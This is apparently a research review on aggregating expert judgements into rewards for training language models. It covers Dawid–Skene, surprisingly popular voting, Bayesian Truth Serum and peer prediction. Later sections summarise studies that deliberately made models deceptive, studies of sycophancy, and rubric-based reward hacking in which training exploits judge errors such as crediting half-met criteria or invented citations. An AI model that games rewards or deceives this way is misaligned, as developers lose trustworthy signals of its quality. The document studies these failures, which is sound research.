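Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when there are only two possible answers, because two checkers who are both wrong must give the same answer. Suppose two checkers are each right 70% of the time. With two possible answers, they are right 84% of the time that they agree. With five possible answers, if checkers who are wrong pick among the wrong answers at random, this rises to 96%.

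Preference comparisons normally have two answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula also depends on a product, β times the gap in rewards. A developer can therefore learn that one checker is more reliable than another without learning how reliable either is. That may be enough for training, and REALM still raised one model's accuracy on PIQA from 46.3% to 65.7%, but it is not enough for setting a pass mark or deciding how much to trust a combined verdict. Letting checkers report a tie or say how much better an answer is would provide more information, if they use those options consistently.

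### How a like-minded group captures the weights

All these methods can fail badly if some experts share errors. Suppose five experts answer ten yes-or-no questions. Three trained at the same school and give identical answers, four of which are wrong. The other two, D and E, work independently and each answer nine questions correctly.

| Questions | Each of the trio | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
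| 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3–6 | right | right | right | right |
| 7–10 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 50% | 50% | |

The trio always forms the majority. If Dawid–Skene starts from the majority's answers, it estimates that the trio is always right and that D and E are guessing. D and E therefore get a weight of zero in the next round, the answers stay the same, and the loop stops with four errors.

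A better starting point would not solve the problem. Three people with 60% accuracy and independent errors would give identical answers to all ten questions only about three times in a million, so under the model, the trio's agreement is strong evidence that they are right. Assuming "yes" and "no" are equally common, the recorded answers are about 186,000 times more probable if the trio are perfect and the others guess than they are under the true accuracies. More questions with the same pattern would further increase the wrong solution's probability under the model.

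Methods that allow negative weights may do more damage, because they can reverse an expert's judgements. If the trio had been wrong on six questions instead of four, and D and E had each still made one error where the trio was right, D and E would each have agreed with the majority on only three questions. Such a method would then treat the votes of the two best experts as evidence for the opposite answers.

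The same pattern of agreement would appear if most specialists had learned a mistaken rule from one textbook or had secretly copied from one chatbot. Questions of value may have no true answer. Among the psychiatrists who disagreed about what a good response was, the method would mainly measure how close each came to the most common framework.

### Adding a few known answers

A few seed questions are enough to settle the direction. Suppose the combined verdicts are right 90% of the time if the method has found the correct direction, and 10% of the time if it has found the reverse. The majority result on five seeds would then identify the correct direction 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks for future work.

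Correcting shared errors takes more seeds. If the developer learns the answer to question 7 and fixes it in the Dawid–Skene loop, the trio's estimated accuracy falls to 90%, and D's and E's rises to 60%. Under the log-odds weights from the previous section, the trio still outweigh D and E by 6.6 to 0.8, so the errors on questions 8, 9 and 10 remain. Knowing the answers to two of the four questions the trio got wrong is a borderline case. With three, the estimates become 70% and 80%, and D and E outweigh the trio by 2.8 to 2.5, so the developer has had to supply three of the four answers to correct the last one.

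The seeds have so little effect because the trio still gets credit for agreeing with each other on the other questions. Scoring the experts only on seeds avoids this, but the scores are noisy unless there are many seeds. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start and anchor a Dawid–Skene estimate for two AI classifiers. That many labels is affordable for code comments but not for research proofs.

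### Modelling dependence between checkers

If the developer knows that the trio share their training, it can count them as one voter. The majority of the three votes (the trio's, D's and E's) is then right on all ten questions, and the agreement scores match the true accuracies of 60%, 90% and 90%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. Treating the judges as independent gives the opposite label from the correct calculation, even if the analyst knows each judge's exact accuracy.

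Medical researchers face the same problem when they assess diagnostic tests without a perfect reference test. In one simulation, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates of accuracy, while allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly. It also found that assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. This is a reason for developers not to use one senior expert's verdicts as the answer key.

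The votes often do not contain enough information to estimate the dependence between checkers. Three checkers can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no votes, which give seven independent frequencies. Dawid–Skene already needs all seven to estimate two error rates for each checker and the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) notes that adding terms for dependence can leave no unique solution.

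Larger panels provide more information, but it can be ambiguous. D and E agree on eight of the ten questions, and two people who were guessing would agree that often only 5% of the time. This suggests that something is wrong with the loop's solution. But the votes would be the same if the trio were right and D and E shared a mistake, so we can't tell from them which group is misled. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises analysts to specify in advance which tests are dependent, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work. For experts, that would mean recording where they trained, whom they work with and which tools they use.

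### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep the individual votes instead of settling on one answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that predicted each annotator's label separately did better than majority voting on subjective tasks. In jury learning, the developer chooses which mix of annotators the model should represent. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer must then decide what to estimate, such as the average preference, the preference of a subgroup or a separate reward for each person.

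Training the reward model on the split in expert votes works well for questions of value, but a proof is either valid or not, however the experts vote. On questions 7 to 10, where the split is 3–2, the reward model still gives the wrong answer the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Reducing the weight of disputed items also helps only a little. With the trio's reliability estimated at 100% and the others' at 50%, RGPO's formula (with its scaling constant at 1) gives a disputed item a weight of 0.59 and a unanimous one 0.88, so the model would still learn the wrong answer with two-thirds of the weight of a unanimous item.

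Disagreement is more useful for choosing which questions to re-examine. All four of the trio's errors are on questions with a 3–2 split, so a developer who paid to have those questions re-examined could find them all. This depends on having D and E on the panel, since the trio alone would have been unanimous. It also requires someone who can determine the correct answer, because the votes do not show which side is right. Asking experts to predict one another's votes can sometimes provide evidence of that.

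## Scoring experts on their predictions of other experts' answers

The votes could not show whether the like-minded trio or the two independent experts, D and E, were right. A developer can learn more by asking each expert both to answer and to predict how the other experts will answer. The predictions help because people who know an unpopular truth often know that it is unpopular. A mathematician who has seen a textbook's rule refuted will expect many colleagues to keep using it, while those colleagues have little reason to expect disagreement.

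### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Its main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

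Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" and expect 80% of the group to agree with them. The other 35% answer "no", but they know that the mistake is common, so they expect 66% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 66, or about 75%. "Yes" is therefore 10 points less common than predicted and "no" is 10 points more common (35% against 25%), so the rule picks "no".

Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can be insufficient to identify the right answer, even with unlimited perfectly rational voters. They compare simple models of the Philadelphia question and a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

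| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are identical, and only the predictions differ. In the Philadelphia model, 95% of people would vote "yes" if the city were the capital, and 67% vote "yes" when it is not. Nobody is certain whether it is, so every prediction falls between 67% and 95%. The actual vote is 67%, so the average prediction must be too high. More generally, an answer gets more votes if it is correct than if it were wrong, so unsure voters underestimate support for the correct answer.

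The proof assumes that voters know how the vote would split in each case. This is a strong assumption, but the rule tolerates some failures of it. Voters who find the forecast too hard and say 50% only move the result towards an ordinary majority vote.

The rule can also select D and E's answer on the questions where the trio outvoted them three to two. If the trio expect 90% of the panel to give their answer, and D and E know about the trio's mistaken rule and expect 60%, the average prediction is 78%. The trio's answer got only 60%, so D and E's answer wins. But if D and E do not realise they are in the minority and expect 20%, while the trio expect 80%, the average is 56% and the trio's wrong answer wins.

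With more than two possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so the developer has to compare what each group of voters predicted about the others. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings. It suggests that a developer who can ask for more detail in either the votes or the predictions may do better to ask for it in the predictions.

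### Capital cities, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. Errors fell most on questions about state capitals, by 48%. They fell by 14% on general knowledge questions, partly because most of the average predictions were close to an even split, so the rule could rarely change the majority's answer.

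Two of the panels consisted of professionals. Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years' experience, judged whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already established the diagnosis in all 80 cases. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. In both studies, the rule's answers agreed more closely with the truth, as measured by kappa, than those from majority voting or any of the confidence-based methods.

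The art study shows how the rule can correct a shared error. The professionals knew that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitated to call an unfamiliar one expensive. This was reasonable for each of them, but a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, while the majority had only a 10% chance. Because the professionals also expected few "expensive" votes, the rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

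Later results are less impressive. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this general kind. One team confirmed the original findings but found no significant advantage over majority or confidence-weighted voting in its own study. Three other studies also found little advantage, but their participants barely beat chance, so there was little knowledge to combine. A related method that adjusts forecasts for shared information worked best on artificial coin-tossing problems and less well on grocery prices, and it reduced errors by only about 1% on basketball games.

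The method is also less reliable with small panels, which is a problem for expert work. Suppose 65% of a field would wrongly say "yes" and experts predict, on average, that 75% will say "yes". A panel of 100 experts chosen at random would reach the right verdict about 98% of the time, but a panel of ten only 74% of the time. With three experts, one "no" vote is enough to make "no" surprisingly popular. That gives the right answer in this example, but the same rule would let one mistaken cardiologist overrule two correct ones.

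### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also manipulate the rule. Suppose three of ten experts favour a company's drug, and everyone expects 33% to do so. The drug loses because its actual support, 30%, is below the average prediction. If one of the ten is a consultant for the company and predicts 0% instead, the average prediction falls to 29.7% and the drug wins.

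Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already proposed a payment that discourages dishonest answers and forecasts. An expert who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of experts who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share this expert predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The constant α sets how much the expert's prediction counts toward the score.

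The first term is the information score, which is positive if the expert's answer is more common than the group predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that people expected from 25% of the group but 50% gave. The information score for that answer is ln 2, or 0.69. The second term, the prediction score, is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

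Suppose everyone predicts that 75% will vote "yes" on Philadelphia and 25% "no", and the actual vote is 65% to 35%. The information score is ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34, for "no" and ln(0.65/0.75), or −0.14, for "yes". Everyone's prediction score is −0.02. With α = 1, each "no" voter therefore gets 0.31 in total and each "yes" voter gets −0.17. All the voters' scores add up to zero, as they always do when α is 1.

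Answering honestly gives the highest expected score because each person's opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. In the Philadelphia model from the table, "no" voters expect 29% of people to say "no", while "yes" voters expect 14%. A "no" voter therefore thinks the group underestimates "no", and expects an information score of 0.32 for saying "no" and −0.14 for saying "yes". A "yes" voter expects 0.01 for "yes" and −0.55 for "no". Both do best by answering honestly, even though the "no" voter expects to be outvoted.

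*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind this result:

- Common prior: before seeing the case, all the experts hold the same beliefs about the possible answers and about what their colleagues are likely to think.
- Symmetric prior: the experts are interchangeable, so it makes no difference which colleague one is predicting.
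- Conditional independence: once the true state of affairs is fixed, one expert's evidence reveals nothing further about another's.
- Large group: one person's answer barely changes the totals.

Under these assumptions, honesty is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, meaning no expert can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. A typical panel of paid experts violates most of these assumptions. A specialist and a generalist are not interchangeable, and checkers who consult the same chatbot do not have independent evidence. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often have very different prior beliefs. Researchers have designed versions of the method for as few as three people, but these still depend on the other assumptions.

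Lehmann describes a study of long-term energy prices in which the formula also gave strange results. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 51%, would have received high scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have received negative ones. A developer who used these scores as weights would have favoured the lower and higher forecasts over the one between them.

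In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but never explained the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when they also received this message. People whose donations were real gave 44%. But this is evidence about the message more than the formula, and the message is true only if other people are honest too. In another experiment, the message affected only women and inexperienced participants, so a developer cannot assume that it would work on senior professionals.

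### Equilibria in which nobody reads the proof

The Bayesian Truth Serum is a form of peer prediction, which scores a person's answer by how it relates to other people's answers when no correct answer is known. A developer could more simply pay two mathematicians $10 each whenever their verdicts on a proof match. If half the proofs are valid and each mathematician is independently right 80% of the time, their verdicts match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and each earns an average of $6.80 per proof. If both always say "valid", each earns $10 per proof without reading anything. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because neither can gain by being the only one to read the proofs.

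Rewarding matching answers also discourages people from reporting specialist knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to call it just a lynx, because the other person probably won't know the species.

The original peer prediction method, from 2005, uses each answer to calculate how likely another person is to give the same answer, and pays for the accuracy of that forecast. It has the same weakness. Lehmann points out that journal reviewers who agreed to reject every paper would earn at least as much as honest ones. In an experiment, online workers paid by this method quickly coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. The experiment made coordination easy because people played many rounds, could see the possible payments and needed no effort to find the true answer.

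Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts who all say "valid" and all predict 100% agreement get a score of 0. If α, the weight on the penalty for inaccurate forecasts, is 1, honest experts also average 0, so as a group they gain nothing by reading the proofs. Setting α below 1 gives an honest group a positive average, because the penalty then cancels only part of the information score. But experts who all reported the opposite of what they believed would earn as much as honest ones.

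Multi-task peer prediction makes lazy agreement less profitable by comparing answers across several questions. In its simplest form, a pair of experts receives

reward = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

If both mathematicians always say "valid", their verdicts match 100% of the time on shared proofs and on different proofs, so they score 0. The honest mathematicians agree on 68% of shared proofs, and their verdicts on different proofs match 50% of the time, so they score the difference, 0.18. Lehmann credits Dasgupta and Ghosh with showing in 2013 that using several questions can make honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium for yes-or-no answers. Later versions allow more answers but can need more questions. One family needs more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers, or over 20 for grades out of ten.

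The guarantee compares honest reports with other ways of reporting the same evidence, so it doesn't stop experts from basing their answers on something easier to see. Suppose half the proofs are neatly written, and both mathematicians accept those and reject the rest. They agree on every shared proof and on half of the mismatched ones, so they earn 0.50, nearly three times the reward for checking the proofs.

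Payments based on the truth avoid this problem, and Lehmann recommends them wherever the truth is available. They can still encourage honesty if the developer checks only a few questions, as long as experts do not know which ones. In one experiment, people did more unpaid work to gather evidence when their pay depended on other people's answers than when they received a flat fee, and they did the most when it depended on the correct answer.

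### Training language models with peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, for cases where a developer has no judge as capable as the model it wants to train. Several models answer the same question. They take turns as the source, whose answer earns the reward, and the target, whose answer a separate model tries to predict. The paper calls this separate model the expert, but it can be far weaker than the others, so "predictor" is a clearer name.

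The predictor sees three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave. It then sees the new question, and the program measures how probable the predictor finds the target's exact answer, with and without the source's answer to help. The source's reward is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 1% to 4%, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, the reward is −0.69. The program adds up these rewards over all targets and predictors. The idea is that an honest and informative answer helps predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who has solved a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

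Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If the beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium with enough participants and predictors drawn from the same population. Both results cover only deviations by a single model, so they do not rule out collusion.

For the training experiment, the researchers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. Four copies of the ordinary model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. A single model with 135 million parameters served as the predictor. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used 120,000 pairs to train the deceptive model by direct preference optimisation. This restored most of the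 accuracy it had lost, and worked better than using grades from a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. The same training barely changed models that had not learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method restored honesty, not that it added knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers as the size gap between models grew. Judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with gaps of more than 100 times. They explain that a weak predictor relies more on the source, because a strong one can work out the target's answer alone. An honest answer therefore helps a weak predictor more, and a deceptive one harms it more. The pattern also held for a model that ordinary RLHF had taught to mislead people.

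The trend is uneven. When honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions, a predictor with 360 million parameters gave the honest version the higher score 79% of the time. That figure was 44% for a predictor with 3 billion parameters and 74% for one with 7 billion.

Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

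| Size of predictor or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The correlations for individual answers are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores are continuous. Averaged by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out where the scores can be trusted and which predictor to use.

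The method can also reward deception when enough participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor still favoured honest answers with two deceptive participants, but gave mixed results with three. Experts who share a mistake could pose a similar problem, because their answers also predict one another well.

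*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also uses the Bayesian Truth Serum as a reward, but its "experts" are 64 answers from one model to the same true-or-false question, each with a forecast of the other answers. The prompt includes a user's opinion, and the aim is to stop the model from adopting it. After training, the share of answers that changed under this pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

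Three of the four other models tested showed no significant improvement on these questions. Rewarding only the information score made the first model give the same answer to every question. Rewarding only the forecasts worked nearly as well as the full formula, which the theory does not explain. A version of the formula with stronger guarantees for small groups did not significantly reduce the problem. These results suggest that a proof that honesty is an equilibrium is a poor guide to what a reward will do in training. Ordinary training on labelled examples also brought the share of changed answers down to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation.

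### When no expert knows the answer

Mytsyk and colleagues warn that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. The same applies to human experts. Suppose 100 mathematicians read a proof with a gap that none of them can detect. Ninety accept it, and ten reject it because they dislike its style. The votes would have been the same if the proof had been valid, so they contain no information about the gap. The verdict therefore depends only on how well the mathematicians predict one another's taste. If they forecast 85% acceptance on average, "valid" is surprisingly popular, but if they forecast 95%, "invalid" is surprisingly popular.

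If the experts all accept the proof and all expect unanimity, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives everyone a score of 0, whether or not the proof is valid, because neither answer is more common than predicted. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, which can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest wording questions to reflect this, for example by asking what is more likely "given current evidence". That wording makes the verdict easier to defend, but using the verdict as a reward still trains the model to satisfy the experts' current beliefs.

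Language models can share many of the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Forecasts of the other models' answers might recover some of the correct answers that the vote missed, if the models that were right also predicted that the others would be wrong. No voting rule could get the remaining 1.6% right, because no model gave the correct answer.

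The rule is most likely to work on hard problems when a few experts know the answer. Suppose one specialist among 20 mathematicians finds a gap in a proof and rejects it, expecting 5% of the panel to do the same. The other 19 accept the proof and expect 1% to reject it. The average forecast is 1.2% and the actual share is 5%, so the rule selects "invalid" despite the 19 votes against it. But if the dissenter had simply misread the proof and expected half the panel to agree, the average forecast would be 3.5%, and "invalid" would still win. Only the specialist could point to a faulty step, but votes and forecasts do not record that.

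## What training does to a reward built from expert judgement

Even if a panel reaches the right verdicts, it can take more than 100,000 scores to train a model on them directly. First Proof's referees spent at least half a day on each report, and at that pace one mathematician would need about 200 years to referee 100,000 proofs. Developers therefore train against a proxy, a program that predicts how the experts would judge new outputs.

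The proxy is usually either a reward model, which gives a number without reasons, or an automated judge, a language model that reads an output and lists which written criteria it meets. In both cases training raises the proxy's score, which isn't quite the same as improving the work or the experts' opinion of it.

### Turning interviews into an automated judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, calibrates its automated judges. Staff first interview senior practitioners about real model outputs, asking which cues they relied on and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales. Other experts then label outputs independently by these standards, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Engineers adjust the automated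 judge until it reproduces these labels about as well as the experts reproduce one another's. The standards stay fixed during this last stage so that nobody can redefine a label to suit the judge.

The company tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted about 150 cited sources into types such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. Their alpha was 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral. Both figures are far above the psychiatrists', partly because a source's type is close to a matter of fact, and partly because the company revised its standards when experts disagreed.

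For comparison, Goldfarb and colleagues gave two AI coding agents a short description of the task and had them write their own rubrics for source quality without expert labels. The calibrated judge also ran on one of these agents, Claude Code.

| Agreement with the experts | Calibrated judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
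| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Some of this gap comes from a difference in definitions. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence, and the agents had no way to know that. Giving the agents the written standards might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not test this. The study does show that a capable model won't arrive at a profession's standards by itself.

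The third row matters most for training, because a reward applies to a whole answer. With a correlation of 0.37, an answer can easily score well with the judge and badly with the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' consensus may be wrong, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

### Reward models compared with peer reviewers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on an unusually large set of expert ratings. Language models proposed hypotheses based on recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers turned these into comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same scientist, which cancels out differences in how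 harshly scientists rate, and trained the model on the comparisons with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula.

On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The best of three leading general-purpose reward models scored 49%, 55% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

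Bao and colleagues also measured how consistently human reviewers rank papers. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that their reward models exceed this level. But the 61.0% comes from conference papers, and nobody measured how often two scientists would agree about the AI's hypotheses.

A proxy can also beat the 61% agreement rate between reviewers without having better judgement than they do. Suppose each reviewer independently matches the majority opinion of the field with probability c. Two reviewers then agree with each other c² + (1 − c)² of the time, so 61% agreement implies a c of about 73%. A proxy that predicted the majority opinion perfectly would therefore match an individual reviewer about 73% of the time, but it would repeat every mistake that most of the field makes.

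Scientists rated hypotheses as more probable when those hypotheses resembled the scientists' own. Nobody checked whether the hypotheses were true. The scientists' preference may be reasonable, since they had presumably thought hard about the problem, but a model trained to get high probability ratings would learn to propose what its judges already believed.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

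Suppose an answer's judged score is its quality plus an error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes nearly the same assumption, but splits the error into the judge's biases and random noise. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model writes 100 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

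The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score at 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so half of the winner's apparent improvement, 1.77, is error.

If a large panel judges the answers and the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their scores removes the errors particular to each expert and leaves a shared error with a variance of 0.3. The standard deviation of the score falls to 1.14 and the winning score falls to 2.86, about 77% of which comes from quality.

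| Who judges the 100 answers | Variance of the error | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| A large panel | 0.3 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| One expert | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| A large panel that cannot see the differences in quality | 0.3 | 0 | 1.37 |

The panel is clearly useful in the second row. In the last row, the answers differ in quality as much as before, but in ways the experts cannot detect. Errors in the experts' scores alone then determine which answer wins, so the winner is no better on average than an answer picked at random. A developer looking only at the scores would still see an improvement.

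Like picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, and longer training resembles picking from a larger batch. In this example, more selection never lowers quality, because quality and error rise together. But quality can fall if a few answers have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose the judge is one expert, and one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an invented but convincing citation, that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. Picking from 1,000 answers instead of 100 raises the average winning score from 4.2 to 8.3, but lowers the winner's average quality from 1.61 to 0.97, because the larger batch usually contains the trick.

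In over-optimisation, training against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a more trusted one. *RubricArmor* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing this in 2023, and lists remedies that researchers have tried since, such as combining several reward models or dropping a random part of the rubric at each training step. These make it harder for training to exploit a quirk of one proxy or one criterion, but do little about a mistake that the experts share.

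### What rubrics fail to penalise

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured over-optimisation in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models from different companies served as the reference. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three reference models.

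With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, for example when a rubric requires a legal memo to give both the statute and the time limit. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

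A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. In medicine, three reference models compared answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

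Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer could be wrong.

The reference models are not doctors, and they may have their own biases against long answers. A program also generated the training rubrics, and experts might write better ones. HealthBench suggests that expert-written rubrics would reduce the imbalance but not remove it, since its physicians still gave 76% of the weight to things an answer should include.

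### Refreshing the experts' judgements

As training changes the model, it begins to write answers unlike any that the experts have graded. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) dealt with this by repeatedly training against a proxy until it was over-optimised, collecting expert judgements of the model's latest outputs, and updating the proxy. In one version, they put a rubric based on the expert's comments into the proxy's prompt and regularly had the expert score 100 outputs to see whether true performance had dropped. In another, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's full written assessments and refreshed it at fixed intervals.

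The "expert" was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded Qwen3-8B's short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI alignment experiments. The table shows each method's gain as a share of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Model in training | How the proxy learned | Expert judgements | Saving over direct training | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
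| Qwen3-8B | Rubric in its prompt | about 3,000 in total | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 3,000, then 1,500 a round | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 20,000, then 10,000 a round | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Rubric in its prompt | not given as a total | 30 times fewer | about 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 3,000, then 1,500 a round | 10 times fewer | 100% |

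A proxy that never learned from the expert recovered 8% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Haiku 4.5, so the rubric added nothing for Haiku 4.5. Fine-tuning worked much better, and another test suggests that the fresh judgements were part of the reason. Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B's training from the original model, using proxies saved from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not.

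The expert's reasons also mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on scores, with as much data as the largest run, was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained only on the written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Weights based on reputation normally apply to scores, so a developer who collects only weighted scores may be missing the most useful part of what the experts know.

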